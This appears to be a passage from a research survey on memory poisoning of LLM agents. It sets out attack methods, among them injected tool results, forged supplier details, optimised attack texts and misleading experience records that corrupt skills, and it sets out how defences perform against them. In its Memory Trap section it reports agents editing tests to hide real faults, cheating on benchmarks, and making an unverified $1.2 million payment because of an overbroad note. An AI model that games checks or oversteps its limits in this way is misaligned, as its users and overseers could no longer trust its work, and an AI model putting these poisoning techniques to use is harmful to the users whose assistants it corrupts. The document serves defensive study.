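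The filters did much better on attacks that contained an obvious sign, such as a command to remember something. PromptArmor caught 84% of these, but only 43% of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of these less obvious attacks from 18% to 47%. Its detection of the obvious attacks fell slightly, and its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

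A filter that looks for commands is unlikely to flag a sentence about how a company normally handles payments. The same sentence could appear in an honest email or a forged one, so the memory system needs a record of where it came from to tell them apart.

Opinions can have the same effect as false facts. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) used biased social media comments that passed security filters, entered an agent's memory, and then shifted its recommendations, opinions, email summaries and drafts. GPT-5.5 resisted the bias better than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in summaries, but the bias still affected its drafts.

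### Checking memories when saving and when retrieving

If an attack is too hard to detect in the incoming text, a defence can instead check each memory before the system saves it and again before the model reads it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) built such a defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much* for office assistants that automatically process incoming email and calendar invitations. An attacker only has to send a message to reach these assistants, even if the user never opens it.

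The first tests used no defence and covered 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models. On average, the agents stored the attacker's content in about 98% of cases, and the planted memory changed their behaviour in about 60% of the tests of the later stage. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini using PromptArmor's method detected 85% of the messages containing direct orders, but only 6% of those with polite requests or false statements.

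The defence, AM-Sentry, offers three policies for saving. The loosest asks a judge model whether a memory is likely to be useful. The middle policy has the judge score each memory from 0 to 1 on its future usefulness u, its reliability r, how closely it resembles an instruction t, and how identifiable and trusted its origin is, o. Ordinary code then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) in an email from an untrusted sender (o = 0.2) gets V = 0.8, so the policy rejects it.

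However, the formula has a serious gap. Suppose the same untrusted sender gives a new phone number for the supplier. The scoring guide sets t at 0.1 for contact details, so V is only 0.08. If the judge rates the number as essential (u = 1), U is at least 0.6 even with a reliability score of zero, and the policy saves the number. The assistant could then follow the payee rule and still confirm the payment with the attacker, using that number.

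In the tests, the middle policy still admitted about 70% or more of the poisoned memories. Under the strictest policy, a judge applies a seven-item checklist that includes possible harm, the source of the memory and whether it contradicts existing memories. A second judge then looks for signs that the attacker's text manipulated the first. This policy admitted 15% of the poisoned memories on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

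AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. The screen removes memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It also removes instructions unless they come from a trusted source. With both this screen and the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three larger models, and about 20% did on Llama.

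Torres and colleagues measured how much the defence impaired ordinary work by giving the agents a simulated working week in which deadlines, meetings and contact details changed. This is a useful test because an honest change can look much like an attack. For A-Mem, one of the five memory designs, they scored the agent's answers against reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek's score stayed close to its level without the defence, while the other models lost between 0.01 and 0.04 under the stricter settings. The agents chose the right tool about as often as they did without the defence. Llama's answers got worse even under the loosest policy, because it rejected many legitimate memories.

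The loss is small for such a large drop in attacks. But the same team wrote the simulated week, and the attackers in the test did not know about the defence, so adaptive attacks could exceed the 12% figure. For example, an attacker who knew the scoring guide could present an instruction as a contact detail.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried another kind of check, training small classifiers on a model's internal activity as it reads a document. The classifiers separated poisoned documents from harmless ones well in each of six models. Most companies that build on a commercial model could not use this check, because they lack access to the model's internals. A classifier trained on one model also performed at about chance on another until the researchers carefully matched the two models' internal representations.

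### Attempts on deployed products

The promotional links that Microsoft reported in February 2026 put a company's text in the user's own request, so they didn't need a poisoned document. The 31 companies that used them were real businesses, not criminal groups. They worked in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made website plugins and code for adding buttons with such links are freely available, and their makers advertise them as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

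A remembered preference for a source can change what an assistant shows its user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a stored preference for certain news outlets changed which outlets agents cited, while an irrelevant memory about houseplants made no detectable difference. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments strangers post there.

However, planted promotion can backfire. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), an independent researcher hid an instruction to promote a brand of wireless earbuds in one of 40 documents and asked seven models for recommendations. With the instruction present, Claude Sonnet recommended the brand 18 percentage points less often, and Claude Opus 46 points less often. These models had the instruction in context when they answered, but a saved memory may no longer contain the wording that triggered this reaction, so the same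 reaction might not protect a user weeks later.

Microsoft has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, including filters for known attack patterns, a separation between user instructions and outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

The Claude Code flaw, which OWASP calls MemoryTrap, needed a stronger attacker. In Cisco's account, a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, the user agreed, and a script in one of the packages ran during installation. The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer and made Claude Code load those files even if the user had turned automatic memory off.

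Claude Code copied the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. When the researchers asked the poisoned assistant where to keep a secret access key, it recommended a source code file that other people on the project could read and gave no warning. Idan Habler of Cisco said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that one poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to the helper agents that an assistant starts.

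Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, gives a poisoned memory less authority when the model reads it, but does not stop a script from changing the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script that runs in the user's name, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. An attacker who can run code on a computer can already do a lot of damage without touching the assistant's memory, but changing the memory also lets them make bad advice persist.

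Neither report documents harm to users. Cisco's researchers showed a working attack, and Microsoft found real attempts but did not count how many succeeded.

Having few known cases is still weak evidence that attacks are rare. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, says one reason is that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation where the attacker plays no part. By then, the false memory looks like something the user once told the assistant. Microsoft advises security teams to search email and chat messages for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source". That search can find an open request for promotion, but it would miss a false phone number in an ordinary price list.

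## One poisoned observation in five memory systems

Most of the tests described so far planted a memory and then checked its effect in one later session. In ordinary use, each new session changes what an assistant's memory contains. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that David Yang and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft published in November 2026, follows one piece of planted text through as many as 60 tasks. It tests five memory systems, so the results also show how much the design of the memory matters.

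### One insertion, many later tasks

The benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks, with each task in its own session. Of these, 93 sequences each contain tasks from only one domain, and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a memory that already holds about 50 harmless conversations.

The attacker acts only once, by adding text to one tool result that the agent reads, usually in the first task. In the banking tasks, the text is an instruction to send $10 to a particular account. The attacker can't change the user's requests, the software or any later tool result. If the agent sends $10 to that account in the ninth task, the instruction must have reached it through memory.

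| System | How it stores and retrieves |
|---|---|
| A-MEM | Saves each session as a note, links it to related notes and sometimes rewrites older ones; retrieves up to five notes, counting linked neighbours |
| Graphiti | Saves each session as an episode and extracts a graph of people, things and the relations between them; retrieves up to ten relations |
| Letta | Keeps a small core memory that goes into every context, plus a conversation history and an archive; searches the history and the archive for five entries each |
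| Mem0 | Uses a language model to extract separate facts from each session; retrieves up to 20 results |
| Memora | Saves facts and search cues with links to the original episodes; retrieves about ten facts and can add the linked episodes |

Insertion is the share of runs in which the attacker's text is in the store after the poisoned session, whether whole, reworded or in part. Retrieval is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returned at least one entry carrying that text. Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and whole-sequence reach is the share of runs in which it did so at least once. Suppose a run has ten tasks, the text arrives in the first, and the agent sends the money in the third and the seventh. Later-task reach for that run is two out of nine, and the run counts toward whole-sequence reach.

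Later-task reach is the product of two rates: how often the system retrieved the text, and how often the agent acted on it when it did. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, A-MEM retrieved the attacker's text for 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those:

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.210

The attack affected about 21.0% of later tasks. The same multiplication gives the reported figure for each of the five systems, so the agents hardly ever did what the attacker wanted without a poisoned entry in the context.

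### Results before and after the attack text was optimised

The researchers first used plain attack texts, then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revise them. Sol received a description of each memory system and reports on where earlier versions had failed. It practised on separate, invented tasks, always starting from an empty memory. The table shows the results for the single-domain sequences before and after Sol's revisions.

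| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Acted on when retrieved | Later-task reach | Whole-sequence reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
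| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Four of the systems saved the attacker's text almost every time. Mem0 saved it less often, possibly because its extraction step reduces a session to facts and can lose an instruction. Graphiti's small gain in whole-sequence reach could be chance, since it is based on only 93 sequences.

Optimisation often made the poisoned text less effective in the session where it arrived. With Mem0, the agent obeyed the text immediately in 21% of runs before optimisation and 10% after, but the rate at which it reached later tasks more than doubled. Someone who tested only the first session would have concluded that the optimised text was less dangerous.

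### Why Graphiti stored the text but seldom retrieved it

Graphiti keeps the full episode, but its search returns only the relations it extracted from that episode. An instruction to send money doesn't fit easily into a statement about how two things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored episode contained the attacker's text word for word, but the search returned no relations that mentioned it. The protection comes from the search method, so a developer who later added full episodes to the results would expose the model to the attacker's stored text.

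Memora does add full episodes to the context. In one run, the direct search did not return the attacker's episode, but it returned a harmless fact that linked to it. Memora followed the link and added the whole episode.

Fuller records also help agents answer questions about past conversations. The sequences that began with about 50 conversations ended with a question about those conversations. Agents with A-MEM and Memora answered 77% and 75% correctly, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three systems. These two also had the highest later-task reach in those sequences. The accuracy figures come from only 31 different questions, but they suggest that a system that preserves useful detail will often preserve an attacker's text too.

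The test compares complete systems, each with its own search method and its own limit on how much it could return, so the results are not a general ranking of memory designs. The results also depend on the model. When the researchers reused the optimised texts with three other models, Graphiti had the lowest later-task reach every time, but Letta's fell from 46% with Luna to 5% with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model, received the attacker's text more often than Luna did but acted on it far less.

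*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found similar reversals when it swapped the memory system and kept the agent software and model fixed. In OpenClaw, replacing the built-in memory files with Mem0 lowered the share of completed attacks by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. In Hermes with the model MiniMax-M3, the same replacement raised the share from 35% to 49%.

### The original entry and its copies

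The attacker's text can return in two ways. In persistence, the memory system retrieves an entry it wrote or changed in the poisoned session. In propagation, it retrieves a later entry that contains the same content. For example, an agent that sends the $10 in the fourth task leaves a record of the payment, which may look like a precedent in the fifth. The benchmark excludes retrieved memories from the record it saves after each session, so the text can't spread just by being copied back into memory. It can spread only through what the agent wrote or did, or through the memory system's rewriting of older entries.

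Among retrievals that carried the attacker's text, an average of 28% included at least one such later entry before optimisation, and 50% did afterwards. These retrievals usually also included the original entry, and the researchers suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. The later entries may be a result of greater obedience as well as a cause of it, because an agent that obeys more often leaves more traces of having obeyed.

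Poisoned memories are harder to clean up once they have spread. The survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues cites SkillJack, an attack through reusable skills derived from an agent's memories, in which 80.0% of attacks continued after the original poisoned records were deleted. When Chen, Xie and colleagues told agents to repair a poisoned memory, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86% of cases, but they also kept all the legitimate memories the test required in only 56%.

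### Letta with an empty memory and a full one

Letta's later-task reach tripled to 46.26% after optimisation, mostly because the agent obeyed the retrieved text more often. The increase in retrieval alone would have raised it to about 17% (0.722 × 0.236), and the increase in obedience alone to about 42% (0.649 × 0.641).

Core memory is a likely explanation, because an entry there doesn't have to be retrieved by search. In one run the researchers traced, the optimised text entered a core memory block in the first session, and that block was still the first memory supplied for the twentieth. When the text affected a sequence at all, it seems to have affected nearly every later task, since Letta's later-task reach (46%) was almost as high as its whole-sequence reach (51%). A-MEM had a similar later-task reach, but it was spread over 71% of sequences.

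Letta puts core memory into every context regardless of topic, but the agent was much more likely to act on the attacker's text when it was relevant to the task. In the mixed sequences, Letta supplied that text for 58% of tasks inside the domain that the attack targeted and 55% of tasks outside it. When the text was supplied, the agent acted on it in 66% of tasks inside the domain and 12% of tasks outside it.

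Letta's later-task reach was zero when its memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. It was 14.29% on the same mixed sequences when memory started empty. This is a fairer comparison than the 46.26%, which comes from single-domain sequences. The table shows the change for all five systems, using the optimised texts.

| System | Retrieval, empty → populated | Later-task reach, empty → populated | Whole-sequence reach, empty → populated |
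|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Letta still saved the attacker's text in 96% of the runs with a populated memory. The researchers suggest that existing memories influence which new information Letta promotes to core memory and how it summarises it. Text that Letta doesn't promote stays in the history or the archive, where a search has to find it among everything else. A further test fits this explanation. Letta's later-task reach fell from 46% when the text arrived at the start of a single-domain sequence to 7% when it arrived halfway through, while A-MEM's fell only from 44% to 32%.

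The zero is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it comes from only 124 runs (31 sequences, each with four attacker goals). Even if these were independent, a true whole-sequence rate of about 2.4% would remain possible. Practice runs for the optimised texts had also used only empty memories. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated attacker a practice store of 1,000 harmless memories, and the resulting attacks still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases against stores that held 3,000. They did not test Letta, but an attacker who expected a full memory there could prepare in the same way.

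Each sequence in *MemoryDojo* contains only one insertion, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker repeats a claim in several documents. The paper also doesn't evaluate any defences.

### Which defences help at which stage

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 defences in a July 2026 benchmark that shares the name *MemPoison* with the earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Its 1,227 cases cover three kinds of attack, which the payee rule can illustrate:

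- A single false entry contradicts the rule outright, for example by exempting one supplier from the phone call.
- Combined entries look harmless separately. One note might say that pre-approved suppliers need no call, and another that this supplier is pre-approved.
- A triggered entry has an effect only in a particular situation, such as an exception for invoices that arrive at the end of the month.

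The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's target, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | When it acts | Single false entry | Combined entries | Triggered entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | Retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparison with trusted memories | Saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Filter for unusual content | Saving | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
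| Language-model judge | Saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Source ranking, comparison and filter together | Both | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Source ranking multiplies an entry's relevance score by a trust weight, from 1.0 for the original background memories down to 0.3 for messages from other agents. It does little against a single false entry, but a combined attack works only if all its pieces are among the three entries the system retrieves. If an attack had three pieces, each with an independent 80% chance of retrieval, the system would retrieve all three 51% of the time. Lowering each chance to 60% would reduce that to 22%.

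Checking entries as they are saved works best when the harm is already visible in the entry. With defences that act at this point, an average of 26% of single false entries still passed every stage and influenced the answer, compared with 47% of triggered entries. To confirm the influence, the researchers removed the planted entries from the retrieved memories and repeated the question, and 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct.

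The comparison with trusted memories was the best single defence against a direct contradiction, but it can also block honest changes. It computes

risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

and rejects an entry whose risk is above 0.58. Here a is the overlap in wording with a trusted memory, s shows whether a detail such as an email address conflicts with that memory, and u shows whether the entry contains words such as "replace" or "update". Suppose a supplier announces a new email address. With s and u both at 1, the risk is already 0.55, and an overlap of about 0.07 is enough for rejection.

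Accuracy on ordinary tasks doesn't measure how often this happens. It was 93.8% with all three defences together and 94.4% with none, but those tasks relied on background memories that the comparison and the filter admitted without checking. Gao and colleagues also tested a control that rejects every update. It held the attacker's success rate to 3.7%, but the agents correctly answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on an honest update. They don't report accuracy on such questions for the other defences.

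They also tested larger memories in Mem0 and MemGPT, the design that Letta developed from. Increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered the attacker's success rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but the rate was still between 39% and 44%. Making Mem0 search only by similarity of meaning cut the rate further, to about 21%, and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory product made by his own company. When he added plainly worded false statements amounting to 1.2% of the stored memories, accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The product's filter, which judges each text without comparing it with other memories, rejected none of the 360 false entries. Source ranking made no detectable difference either. It could overcome a similarity advantage of at most 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the false entries had gained 0.32 by resembling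 the expected questions.

A stronger trust setting raised that margin to about 0.54. In a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved no relevant memories for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places in the context for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores, but he has not built or tested this.

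Defences that act later stop fewer attacks. Zang and colleagues tested eight defences against attacks that otherwise succeeded in 67% to 73% of cases. Labelling memories from tools as untrusted hardly changed retrieval but lowered success to between 51% and 56%, because the agent gave those memories less weight. The most effective defence merged conflicting memories and lowered success to between 41% and 48%. The attacker did not know about these defences or adapt to them.

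Checks at retrieval also repeat their mistakes, because they run on the same memory each time it is retrieved. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested defences on conversations that contained no attack. A model that screened each message before it was saved blocked 0.4% of messages. A similar check at retrieval dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory as a result. The losses had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points. In a blind review of 50 dropped memories, only two contained anything that justified dropping them.

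## Lessons an agent draws from its own experience

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker's text contained a false statement or an instruction, which a careful filter had some chance of catching. But if an agent writes its own rules from finished tasks, an attacker can lead it to the wrong conclusion with only true records. Agents also draw wrong conclusions from their work when no attacker is involved.

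### From finished tasks to general rules

In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short account of each failed attempt and read it before trying again. ExpeL (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared successes and failures across many tasks and turned them into general advice. ReasoningBank (2025) drew reusable strategies from successes and failures, and relied on a model to judge which attempts had succeeded. Later systems write skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for similar tasks.

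In the notation of the memory cycle, the update U now includes a generalising step G. It takes a batch of records, e_1 to e_n, and adds a rule to the store:

M_t = M_{t-1} ∪ {G(e_1, …, e_n)}

The rule can be false even if every record is true.

As with MINJA, the model tends to imitate a retrieved solution, because a worked example gives it a pattern to continue. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, cite researchers who call this experience-following and warn that it spreads errors from one task to the next. The surrounding instructions can strengthen the effect. In *OEP*'s tests of ordinary learning, the prompt told the agent to follow "these proven methods".

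### A harmless example

Suppose a baking-supplies shop runs an assistant that keeps one memory for all its customers. Several customers in mountain towns report that their cakes rose too fast and collapsed. The assistant tells them to use a quarter less baking powder, which is good advice because gas expands more at low air pressure. One customer adds that a collapsed cake ruined a wedding.

The assistant writes a rule based on these conversations: "Always cut the baking powder by a quarter, or the cake may collapse." A month later, a customer at sea level asks for help with a sponge cake. The memory system retrieves the rule, the assistant follows it, and the cake comes out flat.

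Every report was true, and the advice suited every customer who received it. The assistant's error was writing a rule that didn't mention the mountains. An attacker who wanted customers' cakes to come out flat would only need to send similar reports from ordinary customer accounts.

### The OEP experiments

In Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP), as in MINJA, the attacker has only an ordinary account on a system whose users share a memory. The attacker submits cases that each contain a task, a solution and a severe consequence of handling the task differently. Wang and colleagues chose solution methods that work in the submitted case but seldom on ordinary tasks.

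They submitted ten cases for each subject and let the agent write a lesson from them. They then tested the agent on 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that needed tools. In one example, the cases describe trips that ended badly because an agent had booked them without checking the weather. The agent concluded that it must check the forecast before every booking, so it checked unnecessarily before booking a flight for an indoor business meeting.

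The table compares three agents, one of which uses LangChain, a common software library for building agents. Each cell gives the results without memory, after ordinary learning, and after the attack.

| Agent | Maths accuracy | Medical accuracy | Steps per tool request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 83% → 91% → 40% | 84% → 87% → 43% | 1.11 → 1.18 → 2.87 |
| LangChain agent, GPT-4o | 91% → 93% → 39% | 84% → 86% → 45% | 1.14 → 1.16 → 2.83 |
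| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 96% → 99% → 29% | 92% → 93% → 69% | 1.16 → 1.31 → 3.08 |

Ordinary learning raised accuracy in every setting, but the attack pushed accuracy far below that of an agent with no memory. With GPT-4o, the attack caused new errors on 59% of maths questions and 52% of medical questions, and extra tool steps on 72% of requests. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the published prompts give the agent worked cases in the ordinary run and a distilled lesson in the attacked run.

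Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's cases as correct in their own setting, but eight of the ten are stories in which a standard method fails. Most of the effect depends on the text threatening consequences. Without it, the attack's success rate fell from 59% to 15% in maths and from 52% to 10% in medicine.

The test also made it easy to overgeneralise. In the prompt for writing the lesson, the cases were presented as incident records, and the model was asked for the most important principle but not for the conditions under which it applied. The attack had little effect when most cases in the batch were ordinary, and was strongest when the attacker supplied all of them. A busy system that learns from many users at once would therefore be harder to mislead.

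Once the agent had adopted a bad rule, ordinary use did not remove it. In the tool tasks, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further requests. The attack worked better when the agent wrote a rule, but it still succeeded on 47% of maths questions when the agent read the ten cases directly and wrote no rule.

### Why checking each record for truth does not catch this

In the baking example, a fact-checker would approve every report. To find the fault, the checker would have to find out what happens to a cake at sea level, which none of the reports covers.

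Wang and colleagues had a language model audit both incoming messages and stored memories. They even instructed it to look for edge-case rules presented as general principles. On the maths questions, the audit lowered MINJA's success rate from 69% to 15%, but OEP's only from 59% to 40%.

Looking beyond the supplied records worked better. OEP's success in maths fell to 37% when the agent searched for more varied cases before saving a rule, and to 29% when several agents debated the rule first. Wang and colleagues do not report how often either defence would block a good rule.

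### Five ways to influence what an agent learns

An attacker can distort the rule an agent learns without inventing anything, for example by changing which true records the agent learns from. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests five kinds of influence separately, using 1,016 test cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version that differ only in the influence under test. Except when the researchers wrote the memory directly, the model turned a few records into a rule of up to 120 words, then answered new questions with the rule but not the records in its context.

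The success rates below are ranges across six models on multiple-choice questions. They include only questions that the model had answered as intended both without memory and with the clean version. The last column is for a different design, which keeps every record separate, never writes a general rule and retrieves the two most relevant records.

| Influence | In the baking example | Success when the model writes a rule | Effect on a store of separate records |
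|---|---|---|---|
| Direct content | The attacker writes the false rule into memory | 20–91% | Possible with write access; not retested |
| Evidence | Invented reports say that sea-level cakes rose well with less powder | 19–79% | 50% success |
| Scope | True reports come from the mountains, plus a few lucky cakes at sea level | 47–71% | A similar error could occur at retrieval; not tested |
| Selection | The system drops true reports of flat sea-level cakes before writing the rule | 52–84% | None, because the store keeps everything |
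| Order | The same sea-level reports arrive with the lucky cakes last | 37–95% | None in 209 cases |

Claude Sonnet 5 was misled least often in every row. Forged evidence misled it in 19% of cases, but true records misled it in 47% when they came from unrepresentative contexts and in 52% when they were an unrepresentative selection. The rows use different cases, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can resist false evidence fairly well and still learn the wrong rule from true evidence. When Sonnet 5 received the whole pool of records instead of the misleading selection, it behaved as intended on 94% of questions, up from 48%.

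The order of the records did most of its damage when the system revised its rule after each new record, because the last record had a strong influence. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attacker succeeded 54% of the time against this method, 99% against a version that favoured recent records, and 0% when the system wrote the rule once from the complete set. Writing the rule once would not help against forged evidence, misleading contexts or a biased selection, since the success rates for those attacks already come from rules written in a single step.

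An outsider may be able to influence the selection and order of records without access to the memory. If the system keeps only the most recently completed successes, someone who can delay some tasks can affect which records survive. In a simulation, Pan and colleagues reproduced the poisoned selection in all 144 cases by changing only when tasks finished. They assumed complete control over the timing, which a real attacker would rarely have.

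Defences that judged records one at a time achieved little. A language-model judge lowered DeepSeek's average across the five rows only from 58.8% to 57.5%. A-MemGuard, which looks for records that are inconsistent with the rest, cut the success of order attacks from 57% to 21% but not that of biased selection. In the tests of scope, it set aside 46% of the records in the clean histories but only 18% in the poisoned ones. A misleading set of records may be more consistent than honest experience, which is often varied.

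### When the lesson becomes a trusted procedure

A skill can affect more tasks than a single note can, because the agent loads it as the established way to do a whole class of tasks. But skill-writing software is more selective than a plain memory store and tends to keep behaviour that successful tasks support. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) first tested two existing attacks that put harmful behaviour directly into the task records. Only 3 of 36 attempts produced a skill with the complete behaviour.

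The researchers' own attack used 15 tasks that the agent had completed correctly. The attacker could not change the work or its results, but could choose which successes the system learned from and attach explanations that attributed them all to one habit. The system then wrote a skill that recommended the habit too widely.

The attack succeeded in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the task and the skill system. Both extremes came from the task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. On that task, accuracy fell from 79% to 4% in Trace2Skill, which loads its skills in advance, and from 80% to 58% in AutoSkill, which retrieves skills when they seem relevant.

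The attack was much weaker without the attached explanations. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in AutoSkill was 24% under the full attack and 96% when the explanations were removed. Zhang and colleagues also ran OEP in both skill systems, where it succeeded in at most 21% of cases. Most of OEP's cases describe failures, and such systems are probably less likely to keep lessons from those.

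An ordinary user usually cannot choose what a system learns from. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) tested an attacker who could only submit tasks. The attacker's tasks led the agent to add a harmless marker to its work under a particular condition and to state that rule while doing so. The skill-writing software found the rule in several records and copied it into the skill.

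With Qwen3-VL, the agent later completed the task and added the marker in 46% to 51% of cases where the condition held. The figure was 52% when the researchers wrote the rule into the skill themselves, so indirect access was almost as effective as direct access. After five further updates from ordinary tasks, the attack still worked in more than 40% of cases. The attacker invented this rule, whereas the agent arrived at the baking rule by applying a true lesson too broadly.

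### The same failure without an attacker

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what agents learn from legitimate work. In one experiment, an agent made ten repairs where the program was correct but its automated test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent's own notes often recorded a procedure such as changing the test whenever it did not match the program.

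The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the program contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. The agent could not edit the program and should have reported the fault. The table shows how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The last column comes from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

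| Model | Fault hidden, no memory | Fault hidden, full transcripts | Fault hidden, own notes | Change in cheating with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% | +16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% | +19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% | +45 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | +1 point |

For most of the models, the agent's own summary did far more harm than a full transcript of the same sessions. A transcript preserves the evidence that the earlier tests were out of date, which a short summary can omit. After a single repair, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the faults. GPT-5.6 hid 36% without memory and 96% with its own notes.

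On ImpossibleBench, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. Before one of these tasks, the agent noted that its memories concerned a different kind of project, but it followed them after its honest solution failed. Fable 5, the strongest model in the test, cheated in 34% of finished runs, up from 22%. Its overall cheating rate appeared almost unchanged, but that rate counted runs that reached the length limit as honest.

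Another experiment is directly relevant to the payee rule. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some old files and said it didn't need to check first. The model saved a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. In a later simulated task, the model applied a payment set-up that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It did this in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it. Across 200 simulated high-stakes tasks, such notes led to unsafe actions in about 5% of runs for Fable 5 and 80% for Sonnet 4.6.

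Liang and colleagues distinguish errors in writing a note from errors in applying it. A judge model rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction. The narrower notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so more careful wording may not be enough. GPT-5.6 rarely turned a permission into a standing rule, but its notes also made it less cautious.

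### How much of the harm needs an adversary

*The Memory Trap* shows that an agent can overgeneralise badly from honest work. It does not show how often this causes harm in practice, because the researchers chose later tasks that lay outside the proper scope of the notes. A rough calculation separates the two:

rate of harm = (share of tasks where the rule is wrong) × (chance that the agent applies it there)

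Suppose 1% of failing tests catch a real fault and the rest are out of date. An agent that hides 82% of real faults would do harm in about 0.8% of its repairs and be right to change the test in nearly all the others. The user might notice only the time saved, even if one of the rare errors exposed a whole database.

An attacker can increase both how often a stored rule is wrong and how often the agent uses it. OEP's attacker chose methods that fail on most ordinary tasks, and the threatened consequences made the agent more likely to adopt and apply the resulting rule. In the maths tests, using only true but unrepresentative cases gave the attack a 15% success rate, about a quarter of the full attack's 59%. Even the 15% is partly due to the attacker's choice of cases. In SkillPoison's test of whether one sentence follows from another, the selected successes did no measurable damage without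 the attached explanations.

These experiments used different agents and tasks, so they can't show in general how much of the problem comes from the agent and how much from the attacker. They do suggest that agents already tend to overgeneralise, and that an attacker mainly determines which lesson they overgeneralise and how far. More capable models don't reliably avoid this. OEP succeeded on 31% of maths questions with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with the more capable GPT-4o, though Fable 5 resisted its own misleading notes better than the weaker Claude models did.

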